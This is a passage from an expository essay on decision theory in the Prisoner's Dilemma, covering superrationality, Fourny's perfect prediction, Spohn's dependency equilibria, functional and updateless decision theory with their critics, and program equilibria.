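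Other researchers have had real twins play the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that twins are more likely than strangers to cooperate with each other, but that there is no sign the replica argument is the reason. Twins usually care about each other, and that alone would change their payoffs. Other kinds of similarity raise the same problem, since people tend to like and trust those who resemble them. To support the evidential account, an experiment would have to separate the belief "this person will do what I do" from the feeling "I don't want to let this person down".

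People do treat their own choices as a guide to other people's. The students in the small-talk experiment by Manson and colleagues mostly did so, and their guesses were no better than chance. An evidential reasoner with the same habit could easily believe the threshold had been passed when it hadn't.

### The same answer but separate choices

Ken Binmore objects that arguments like Hofstadter's leave out possible outcomes. According to *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, his criticism is that they restrict the game to the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players make the same move, and so turn two separate decisions into one collective decision. Row can still defect while Column cooperates, and predicting that a rational Row never will doesn't remove that option.

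Hofstadter can reply that he hasn't removed any options, only pointed out that two people who reason correctly from the same premises will reach the same conclusion. This is true, but it is equally true if the correct conclusion is to defect. Sobel's players also make the same choice, and they defect. The fact that both players reach the same answer therefore can't show which answer is correct.

The arithmetic example makes the difficulty worse. The schoolgirl knows that if 49 is the right answer, the boy will get 49 too, but it would be absurd for her to settle on 49 because she would like everyone to write it. One of the two answers was impossible from the start, and she has to work out which. By the same reasoning, if reason requires defecting, the players could never have got 3 each, and the fifth step of the argument compares a real possibility with an outcome that could not happen.

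The best reply is that this problem, unlike the division, may have no answer that is independent of the comparison. To find the correct way of reasoning for people in the players' position, it seems reasonable to ask how such people would do if they all reasoned in a given way, and they do best when they all cooperate. Functional decision theory turns this test into a general rule. But the reply assumes that we should judge a way of reasoning by what would happen if everyone like the reasoner used it. A causal theorist would judge the act by its own effects, and the game's symmetry doesn't force them to do otherwise.

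### Opponents who reason differently

Binmore also expects a rational player to be able to cope with opponents who don't reason as it does. Hofstadter's definition applies only within a group whose members are superrational and know it, so by itself it doesn't determine what a player should do when some of the others aren't superrational.

Suppose Column reasons exactly as Row does with probability s, and otherwise decides in some unrelated way. Row gives up 1 by cooperating instead of defecting, but with probability s this means that Column also cooperates instead of defecting, which is worth 2 to Row. Row should therefore cooperate if 2s is more than 1, that is, if s is more than one half. Against known defectors, s is 0, so Row defects.

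This fits with the threshold of 3/4. If Column is a fellow reasoner half the time and otherwise tosses a coin, the two players' moves always match in the first case and match half the time in the second, so they match 3/4 of the time overall.

With this extension, a superrational player isn't helpless against other kinds of player. But it has to estimate s, and a mistake can leave it with 1. Constrained maximizers faced a similar difficulty because they had to recognize one another, but Row has to judge how Column reasons instead of how Column is disposed to act. That may be harder, since two people can behave alike for years while reasoning quite differently.

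### How alike is alike enough

Most people fall somewhere between being replicas of one another and being wholly unrelated. A player can estimate the resemblance by treating their own decision as a sample of one. Suppose they consider every rate of cooperation among people like them, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. Before deciding, they think another such person will cooperate with probability 1/2. If they find themselves cooperating, that probability rises to 2/3. This evidence is too weak to justify cooperating under the standard payoffs, which require 3/4, but it would be more than enough in Lewis's game.

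A player may also have taken the evidence into account before acting. By the time Buresh chose, he had already treated his inclination to cooperate as a sign of what others would do, so his final choice gave him hardly any more evidence about them. Even an evidential reasoner in his position might therefore have defected, because the chance that others would cooperate was about one third whether he cooperated or defected.

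Hofstadter would say that Buresh stopped too early. If calculating people have good reason to expect some cooperation and decide to exploit it, the others will calculate in the same way and there will be nothing left to exploit. This is convincing if the players really do follow the same steps to the end. But players who agree about almost everything may still disagree about the last step, and that is enough to make them choose differently. The argument therefore depends on how closely the two players' reasoning agrees on this particular decision. Their general intelligence, background and character are relevant only as evidence of that agreement.

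### Superrationality in other symmetric games

In *Superrational types*, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) formally define Hofstadter's idea. An outcome is superrational if all the players choose the same act and none would do better if they all chose a different one. Tohmé and Viglizzo prove that every symmetric game has at least one such outcome, and that this remains true if players may choose at random.

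The definition works well in some of the earlier games. In the High and Low game, where Sobel's players failed, both choose High. In Chicken, both swerve and get 3. The definition works less well when there is a tie. Two drivers would do equally well if both kept left or both kept right, and they can't work out which side to pick just from knowing that they reason alike.

Superrational players can also do worse than ordinary ones. Suppose two people each get 1 if they choose different acts and nothing if they choose the same one. Superrational players who don't randomize will choose the same act and get nothing. The best they can do is choose at random, which gives each an expected payoff of only 1/2. Ordinary players can get 1 each in equilibrium, although they need some way of deciding who does what.

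The definition fails when the players' positions differ. If two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet, no common choice is best for both. These two don't face the same problem, as Hofstadter's argument required.

### Fourny's perfect prediction

Ghislain Fourny wanted an argument for cooperation that didn't rely on symmetry. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), he assumes that the players act rationally and foresee the outcome correctly, and that they would still have done so if any of them had chosen differently. This lets him eliminate, one by one, the outcomes that don't fit these assumptions.

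In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this takes two rounds:

1. A player who defects is sure of getting at least 2. Nobody would therefore cooperate while foreseeing a payoff of 1. This rules out both outcomes in which one player exploits the other.
2. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. A player who cooperates is now sure of 3, since the players know that a lone cooperator is impossible. Nobody would therefore defect while foreseeing a payoff of 2, and this rules out mutual defection.

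This leaves mutual cooperation. Fourny then checks that it is rational for Row to stay there. If Row had defected, Column would have foreseen it and would not have cooperated, so Row would have got 2 instead of 4.

The same procedure works in games without symmetry. In each round, one finds the highest payoff that each player can guarantee, counting only the outcomes that are left, and strikes out every outcome that gives either player less. Fourny applies it to this game:

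| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Centre | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Row can guarantee 5 by playing Bottom, and Column can guarantee 3 by playing Right. Only the outcomes worth (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) give both players at least that much. With the other outcomes ruled out, Row can guarantee 6 by playing Top, and Column can guarantee 8 by playing Left, so only (6, 8) is left. The game's Nash equilibrium is (5, 6), which is worse for both. To reach (6, 8), Row has to play Top, even though Bottom would give Row more whatever Column plays.

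The procedure leaves at most one outcome. If it leaves one, no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. In Chicken, it leaves none. Swerving guarantees 2, which rules out the crash. Going straight then guarantees 4, but no outcome gives both drivers 4. Fourny's assumptions are therefore stricter than Hofstadter's, whose players swerve. Of 12 million games with three acts for each player, about 9 million had a solution.

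The argument depends on what would have happened if Row had defected. A causal theorist says that Column, in another room, would still have cooperated. Fourny answers that one event can depend on another without being caused by it. He distinguishes this view from evidential decision theory on the grounds that his view concerns what *would* have happened, rather than what one act indicates about another. But his argument requires both that Column predicts Row correctly and that Column would still have been right if Row had acted differently. A perfect record of predictions doesn't establish the second condition.

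Fourny points out that the players needn't be transparent, as long as both believe they are. He suggests this may describe some honest people, who feel others can see through them and so don't try to cheat. Two such people would get 3 each. One of them paired with someone who didn't share the belief would get 1.

### Spohn's dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each player treats the other's move as independent of its own. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn allows the moves to be correlated. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a *dependency equilibrium* as a shared belief about what everyone will do. Under that belief, every act a player might perform has the highest expected value, given what that act indicates about the others.

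Suppose the players believe that the four outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Row defects | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Column cooperates with probability 3/4 if Row cooperates and 1/4 if Row defects. Row's expected payoff is 2.5 either way, and the same is true for Column, so this is a dependency equilibrium. It gives each player 0.5 more than mutual defection.

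Other dependency equilibria are better still. If the probability of mutual cooperation is 5/9, that of mutual defection 2/9, and that of each remaining outcome 1/9, cooperating and defecting are each worth about 2.67. A series of such beliefs converges to certain mutual cooperation, which is worth 3. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that every game of this type has infinitely many dependency equilibria that both players prefer to mutual defection.

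Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, however, because the players may believe that their moves are independent. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows that, in its model, any outcome that improves on an ordinary equilibrium for the players can be a dependency equilibrium. Spohn's theory therefore shows that cooperation can be consistent with the players' beliefs, but they still have to arrive at the right beliefs together.

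This approach also has to explain how the players' moves could be correlated when neither causes the other. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* suggests that the players may believe a common cause influences them both, such as a shared upbringing or, in the extreme case, identical wiring. The paper considers the objection that a choice is an *intervention*, which in causal models means it is set from outside and cut off from its usual causes. Row's choice would then be cut off from the common cause and would no longer be evidence about Column.

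Spohn answers that agents can take into account, when deciding, that their own beliefs, desires and intentions cause their acts. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) uses "reflexive" models, which include the agent's own decision-making, to argue that even causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem and drink Kavka's toxin. Most causal decision theorists have taken the opposite view, because they think that an agent should treat the causes of its decision as already settled when deciding. For Spohn's answer to help the prisoners, Row must be able to regard its decision as still open while also regarding it as the product of a state that it shares with Column.

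## Decision theories that choose a procedure rather than an act

On Spohn's account, Row must treat its decision both as open and as the product of something it shares with Column. Row could instead decide directly about what they share. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should think of itself as choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. If Column is an exact copy of Row, the same procedure produces both moves, and Row can ask which output would be better.

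Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on artificial intelligence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Few if any academic decision theorists accept the theory, and much of the argument about it has taken place on blogs and the forum LessWrong.

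### What the agent varies and what it holds fixed

Suppose two calculators both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither affects the other, but both displays depend on the same arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence*. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink.

These theories treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes in beliefs, preferences and observations and returns an act. A copy of the agent and a predictor with an accurate model of the agent both depend on this function, just as two calculators given the same sum both depend on its answer.

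All the theories compare imagined worlds, one for each option. They differ in what else should change in the imagined world when the choice changes.

| Theory | What changes with the choice | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | The act and everything it is evidence about | Whatever the act gives no evidence about |
| Causal | The act and its effects | Everything else, including predictions already made |
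| Functional | The procedure's output and everything that depends on it, including copies' acts and accurate predictions | Everything else, including mere coincidences |

In symbols, let V be the agent's payoff and E its expected value. The expression do(X) means setting X from outside and letting only its consequences change. The agent picks the act a that maximizes:

- Evidential: E(V, given that the act is a)
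- Causal: E(V, given do(the act is a))
- Functional: E(V, given do(the procedure's output is a))

Evidential and functional agents both cooperate with a copy of themselves, but they respond differently to a blackmail letter. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't.

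Once the letter has come, paying would be evidence that the house has no termites, so the evidential agent pays. But her procedure affects only when she gets the letter, not whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is one in ten and the predictor makes no mistakes, someone who would pay loses $100,900 on average and someone who would refuse loses $100,000. Causal and functional agents both refuse.

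### The copy and the hitchhiker

Against an exact copy, with the payoffs used here, a functional agent reasons as follows:

1. Column is running the same procedure as Row on the same information.
2. If the procedure's output is "cooperate", both cooperate and Row gets 3.
3. If its output is "defect", both defect and Row gets 2.
4. Row therefore cooperates, and so does Column.

In the second step, a causal reasoner would change Row's move and hold Column's fixed. Hofstadter's superrational players reach the same result as an agent using functional decision theory, but the theory also covers people who only predict the agent.

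Parfit's hitchhiker is a case of this kind. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift into town for $1,000, which the agent would withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. Nothing will force the agent to pay, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The agent is in much the same position as Gauthier's farmer, who will never see his neighbour again, but the agent has far more at stake.

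In town, a causal agent sees that paying would cost it $1,000 and achieve nothing, so it doesn't pay. An evidential agent doesn't pay either, because it already knows it has been rescued. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver almost certainly leaves them there.

The functional agent considers what its procedure should give out for the situation "I have reached town":

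- Pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

It pays, and with these figures paying is the better output as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Strangely, the agent still does this calculation at the cash machine, and gives great weight to the possibility of being left in the desert even though it can see that it is safe. A causal or evidential agent uses what it sees to rule out possibilities, whereas a functional agent uses it only to identify which part of its procedure it is now deciding about. Here that is the part that deals with having reached town, and the driver's forecast depended on it.

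### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai had proposed a closely related idea, updateless decision theory, in 2009. Its agent chooses a *policy*, which assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. In a reply to MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Abram Demski explains that the agent evaluates all policies by a fixed *prior*, the probabilities it had before observing anything. It picks the policy with the highest expected value, then does what that policy prescribes.

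William MacAskill objected that judging by the prior would make people ignore what they learn. If someone's prior is that they prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but they taste both and find that they prefer hummus, they should now choose hummus. Demski agrees, because the best policy by the prior was "eat whichever I turn out to like". Such an agent uses information whenever a policy that uses it does better.

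The theory becomes more controversial when the best policy requires a sacrifice after bad luck. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of (0.5 × 10,000) − (0.5 × 100) = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. The updateless agent therefore pays on tails, although it knows it can no longer get the $10,000.

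Demski describes functional decision theory as an umbrella term for theories of this sort, and updateless decision theory as a more concrete example. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of their theory that chooses policies. An agent following either theory cooperates with a copy of itself and pays the driver.

This comes close to version (A) of Gauthier's principle, under which an act is rational if it comes from a disposition the agent acquired in the reasonable belief that it would be beneficial. But the updateless agent need never have acquired such a disposition. It asks which policy would have been best to have, even if it first considers this at the cash machine.

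### Commitment without a device

A causal agent in the desert would sign a contract that forced it to pay, but a functional agent doesn't need one. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) calls this "costless commitment" because the functional agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, without paying for a commitment device or needing an opportunity to use one beforehand.

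The functional agent also escapes MacIntosh's complaint about agents whom an earlier choice compels to cooperate. It could walk away from the cash machine, but paying is the best thing to do according to its own theory, so it would have no trouble intending to pay. Anyone who accepts the theory has therefore overcome the rational limit on self-change that stopped the threat-ignorer from endorsing her own refusal, though this leaves open whether anyone should accept it.

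Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Parfit would reply, as he did to Gauthier, that binding oneself is different from performing the act, and that only the binding has good effects. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Without the blindfold, it would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the predictor will have left the million out. It seems odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid free information.

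The agent can commit itself without a contract, but the commitment helps only to the extent that others can predict what the agent will do. If the driver couldn't tell honest people from liars, the agent's procedure would have no influence on the rescue, and the agent would keep the $1,000.

### An evolutionary test

Topper put functional agents into simulated populations to see whether they would spread. In the first simulation, 10,000 agents played one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas. A third were functional agents, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected, as causal decision theorists would. The agents met at random 100 times in each generation. Before each game, each player received a signal that identified the other's type correctly 90% of the time.

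After each generation, the program copied 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, and removed 1%, favouring low scorers. It also gave 0.1% of the agents a new type at random.

Topper's payoffs were 10, 7, 4 and 1, which have the same spacing as the ones used here, so his results convert easily. Suppose a functional agent receives the signal "functional". At the start, its partner is functional with probability 0.9 and has correctly identified the agent with probability 0.9, so the chance that the partner is using the same procedure on the same signal is 0.81. Cooperating gives up 1 and gains an expected 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, so the agent cooperates. It defects on the other two signals.

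| Type | Average payoff in the first generation |
|---|---|
| Functional agent | 2.93 |
| Always defects | 2.7 |
| Always cooperates | 1.7 |

The functional agents came to dominate the population, even when Topper lowered the signal's accuracy to about 65%. At 60% or below, they judged cooperation too risky and always defected, so they did exactly as well as the defectors.

Functional agents also took over when defectors heavily outnumbered them at the start, but this result is weaker than it looks, because random changes of type, not their own success, raised their share of the population to the point where cooperation benefited them. Topper reports that they began cooperating only when the two groups were about equal in size, and that without the random changes the ratio stayed at around nine defectors to one functional agent.

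In a second test, 3,000 agents faced the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who was right 99% of the time. The functional agents, who took one box, quickly replaced the causal ones. Topper then chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random. The functional agents quickly dominated again in three of the six runs. In those three, the predictor was right at least 68.9% of the time.

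The simulations show that an agent benefits from being a conditional cooperator when others can identify its type, but Gauthier's calculation had already shown that. They don't show that functional reasoning produced the benefit, since an agent with no decision theory but a fixed habit of cooperating on the signal "functional" would have done equally well. Agents also couldn't fake signals, so Topper left out the impostors who can exploit Gauthier's constrained maximizers. Topper also admits that the design is flawed, because a mistaken signal makes agents defect even when they know that only functional agents remain.

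### What a causal decision theorist would turn itself into

A causal decision theorist who sees all this might want to change its own decision procedure. Suppose it can do so on Tuesday. On Friday, two Newcomb predictors, each right 95% of the time, will each offer it a choice of boxes. The first inspected the agent on Monday and has already filled its opaque box or left it empty. The second will inspect the agent on Wednesday.

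On Tuesday, the agent judges each possible rewrite by its effects. The second predictor will read whatever the agent writes. If the new procedure takes only the opaque box, the second predictor will probably put the £1,000,000 in, and the agent can expect £950,000. If the new procedure takes both boxes, the agent can expect £51,000. So the agent writes a procedure that takes only the opaque box from the second predictor.

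Nothing the agent writes on Tuesday can affect what the first predictor did on Monday. Whatever the chance that the first opaque box is full, a procedure that takes both boxes gets £1,000 more than one that takes only the opaque box. The agent therefore writes a procedure that takes both boxes from the first predictor.

| | Inspects on Monday, before the rewrite | Inspects on Wednesday, after it |
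|---|---|---|
| What the rewritten agent takes | Both boxes | One box |
| What it can expect | £51,000 | £950,000 |
| What an agent that was functional all along can expect | £950,000 | £950,000 |

The rewritten agent is therefore not a functional agent, because it will only ever one-box if the predictor's information comes from after the rewrite. Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, likewise notes that self-modification can't save a causal agent in Newcomb's problem if it begins after the predictor's inspection, but plausibly can if it comes before. Even if the first predictor foresaw the rewrite, that doesn't help, because on Tuesday the agent saw no way for what it wrote to causally affect Monday's box.

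Copies raise the same issue. If someone copied the agent on Monday, and the two copies can't read each other, each copy's rewrite changes only its own move. Each goes on defecting against the other, and they get 2 each. If someone copies the agent on Wednesday, Tuesday's rewrite has already determined what both copies will do. Provided that the agent cares how they fare, it makes itself cooperate with its later copies, and they get 3 each. (Monday's copies might do better if they could read each other's new procedures, but then each would be writing for a reader who was also rewriting itself.)

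The new procedure must also be stable. A causal agent in the desert would rewrite itself to pay the driver, but by its old standard it should rewrite itself again as soon as it reached town. The first rewrite therefore has to remove the old standard as well, so that the agent no longer wants to change back. Otherwise, a perceptive driver will leave the agent in the desert.

Causal decision theory implies that its followers should stop using it for future problems, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this heavily against the theory. They report that some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept the implication and hold that such inconsistency over time is rational. Causal theorists can reply that they evaluate rewriting one's own decision procedure by its effects, as they would any other act, and that its effects are good. But they then have to accept that an agent should treat two predictors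 with the same track record differently because one made its prediction two days earlier.

A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, argues that hardly anyone faces this problem because, before they changed, nobody was predicting them closely enough for it to matter. This is plausible for detailed predictions of how a person reasons. Cruder predictions, based on someone's family or nationality, may well predate any change they make, but for those predictions it isn't clear that even a functional agent should take one box.

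### Which procedures count as the same

Functional decision theory needs a way to tell which things depend on the agent's procedure, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign in front of an answer only when ours doesn't. The two calculators do the same calculation if foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different calculations if the sign means what it means here. MacAskill concludes that there are only two physical processes, and that the calculation each performs depends on how we choose to interpret it.

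The problem gets worse if we allow enough interpretations, because some part of the American economy might then happen to have the same structure as the agent's procedure. The agent would have to imagine the economy changing whenever it imagined taking a different number of boxes.

This objection is least troubling for exact copies in identical situations, because they will make the same movements however anyone interprets them. But most players are not exact copies, and most predictors don't simulate anyone. MacAskill imagines a predictor who has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's procedure, so functional decision theory apparently treats the correlation as a coincidence and recommends taking both boxes. Demski suggested that the theory could accept this result. MacAskill answers that it would then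 lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the forecast.

He also objects to the sharp line this requires. We could replace the crude predictor with gradually more sophisticated ones until we reached one who modelled the agent in detail. At some point, a tiny change in the predictor would switch the right choice from two boxes to one. A functional theorist could reply that dependence comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow when they say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence but doesn't eliminate it. The recommendation would still switch at some point, as any recommendation based on expected value does when a probability crosses a threshold. This reply is reasonable, but it needs a measure of dependence, which nobody has supplied.

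*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay, explains why dependence can't be measured by how likely the other player is to cooperate if one's own procedure turns out to recommend cooperating. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to take both boxes, and the predictor tests for the gene. Learning that one's procedure recommends taking one box would be evidence that one lacks the gene. The measure would count this correlation as dependence, which would turn functional decision theory into a form of evidential decision theory, although it was meant to ignore such correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that finding out what depends on what is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

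### Supposing that a computation had a different output

Even if we knew which things ran the same procedure, the agent would have to imagine that procedure giving a different output. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if the procedure returns "cooperate", supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, makes this point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians do suppose false things in order to refute them. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime number, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. But anything follows from a contradiction. If we reason this way about the agent's procedure, then supposing that it recommends taking both boxes would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it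 is full.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good account of such reasoning the theory's main drawback, but they think the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. The agent also needs to know only how a prediction of its choice would differ if it chose differently, which doesn't require a general theory of impossible suppositions.

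This reply works best for an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do, because its own output is like an unproved conjecture. It works less well for an agent that is almost certain. Yudkowsky and Soares want their agent to take one box even when it is nearly sure that it will, so it must seriously consider taking both, which it has excellent reason to think impossible.

Schwarz asks why they don't use an ordinary supposition instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". Such agents could easily exist, so the supposition wouldn't be impossible. This would bring the theory closer to Gauthier's, and Schwarz complains that the paper he refereed didn't mention *Morals by agreement*. Demski thinks updateless decision theory also avoids the difficulty in single-player problems, because comparing policies by the prior doesn't require any false mathematics. The difficulty returns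 when several players reason about one another, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal theorists also suppose impossible things, since they imagine the agent's act changing while its procedure stays the same. Schwarz denies this. He says that when causal theorists ask what would happen if someone took one box, they can imagine a person whose procedure recommends one box, while leaving the contents of the box as they are.

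### When the policy is plainly costly

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe, so there is no reputation to protect.

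According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box. If the procedure's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there, and the agent would save $100. MacAskill thinks this recommendation violates a basic requirement on any decision theory, that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best outcome.

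A commenter on MacAskill's post replies by asking what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken the left box, so an agent who does see a bomb must be facing one of the predictor's rare mistakes. In that case, updateless decision theory agrees that the agent should pay the $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes this ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

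Demski defends the recommendation. He argues that because the case description gives the predictor's error rate, it implies a range of ways things could have gone, and the agent should choose the policy that does best across all of them. Someone whose policy is to take the left box burns to death once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise loses nothing, while someone whose policy is to take the right box nearly always loses $100. Taking the left box is the better policy unless burning to death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

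Critics can agree that this would have been the better policy, but they deny that it gives the agent any reason to burn once the bomb is there. Parfit and Gauthier have the same disagreement over the coconut, except that Parfit's threat-ignorer had at least spent some time protected by her disposition, whereas this agent may never have thought about bombs or predictors before.

The July 2026 post suggests reconciling functional and causal decision theory through a general commitment. Readers would commit now, before they meet any predictors, to do whatever it would have been good to commit themselves to. They would then pay the driver, refuse to pay some blackmailers and, if extremely unlucky, take the left box, but nobody would have to claim that taking it is rational. On this reading, functional decision theory describes how to bind oneself well, and its advice doesn't compete with causal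 decision theory's advice about single acts.

MacAskill proposes a similar theory, which he calls global causal decision theory. On this theory, we should judge people, habits and acts separately, each by its own effects. Defecting may then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the right sort of person would cooperate. This is much the same as Parfit's rational irrationality, though MacAskill dislikes that name. The July 2026 post objects that his proposal covers only dispositions people have already formed, so it doesn't help in situations they didn't anticipate.

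Accepting the truce means giving up functional decision theory's distinctive claim, that an agent at the cash machine has good reason to pay. The truce also requires that a person be able to make the general commitment and keep it when faced with a bomb. Whether anyone could do so is, according to the post, an empirical question.

Schwarz thinks an easier way to build agents who cooperate and resist blackmail is to change what they want, much as MacIntosh recommended, and leave them causal reasoners. An agent too proud to give in to a blackmailer, for example, will refuse to pay. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like it practically never arise.

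He also describes a case with no predictor in which functional agents do worse than causal ones. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So functional decision theory recommends that he have children, although he is already alive and his choice can't change that.

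Defenders often reply that such cases are unfair. In a comment on the June 2026 essay, one reader points out that anyone can invent a world that punishes the followers of a particular theory, and says that functional decision theory wins in fair problems such as the hitchhiker. But the predictor in the bomb case responds only to what she expects the agent to choose, as the driver does in the hitchhiker problem, so she isn't punishing functional agents for their theory. Schwarz adds that causal theorists won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the result depends partly on a box whose contents the agent can't control.

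### Opponents whose choice doesn't depend on one's procedure

Functional decision theory gives an agent no power over a player who neither resembles nor predicts it. Topper shows this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a causal decision theorist, an agent using the theory imagines its own output changing while the opponent's move stays the same, so it defects.

| Column | What a functional Row does | What Row gets |
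|---|---|---|
| Is an exact copy of Row | Cooperates | 3 |
| Predicts Row's move and matches it | Cooperates | 3 |
| Always cooperates | Defects | 4 |
| Always defects | Defects | 2 |
| Is a causal decision theorist choosing at the same time | Defects | 2 |

Row reasons the same way in every line of the table, but what Row can achieve depends on Column. If two functional decision theorists each mistake the other for a causal decision theorist, both will defect, and further thought will help only if it corrects the mistake.

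A functional agent can sometimes get a selfish opponent to cooperate. Suppose Hume's first farmer is an ordinary maximizer who can predict what his neighbour will do. If the neighbour follows functional decision theory, the first farmer will help him with the harvest, because he can see that the neighbour will return the favour. He doesn't have to share the neighbour's theory, but he does have to base his choice on what he expects the neighbour to do.

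The same is true of threats. Suppose exposure would cost an agent $1,000 and a blackmailer demands $100 for his silence. If he threatens only people he expects to pay, and he is right 95% of the time, someone who would pay loses $95 on average and someone who would refuse loses $50, so a functional agent refuses. If he threatens everyone without predicting what they will do, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so a functional agent pays like anybody else. The answer could change again if he threatened everyone because he expected most people to pay, since his threats would then depend on his victims' procedures.

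## When every player can choose what kind of agent to be

The blackmailer can change his disposition too. If his victims become people who refuse, he might become someone who threatens everybody without predicting how they will respond, and they would then do better to pay. Gauthier's chooser and the causal decision theorist who rewrote itself both took the other agents' dispositions as given. When everyone can change, the best disposition for each agent depends on what the others choose, so choosing a disposition is itself a game.

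### The program game

Theorists study this larger game as a *program game*, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's text and then makes its player's move in the original game. The players can't intervene after submitting their programs. A disposition therefore always lasts until the time to act, and the other side can always read it. Gauthier's critics doubted that people could count on either condition.

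*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 and a dollar spent cleaning their own town's streets at 3. If neither cares about the other's streets, the payoffs per dollar are 5, 4, 3 and 2, each 1 higher than the payoffs used here. If the managers decide separately, both will clean their own streets. But if both funds use open-source software to allocate the money, each program can read the other's code before spending anything.

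The economist Preston McAfee described this kind of game in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Such a pair is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the larger game, so it meets Beckmann's demand that theorists include the choice of disposition in the game.

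All four found that a very simple program can sustain cooperation. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. (A program can make this comparison because it can contain instructions for reproducing its own text.) *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 3 each. If Row submits anything else, Column's CliqueBot defects and Row gets at most 2, so neither player has a reason to change.

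Two CliqueBots cooperate only if their texts match exactly. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has worked on more robust programs, tells Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that an extra space would make them defect against each other, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". A programmer could add a list of approved partners, but would then have to decide in advance whom to trust. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

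### Cooperating on a proof

A more natural program runs its opponent's program and copies what it does, but two such programs never reach a decision, because each runs the other, which runs the first again. Two constrained maximizers have the same circularity problem.

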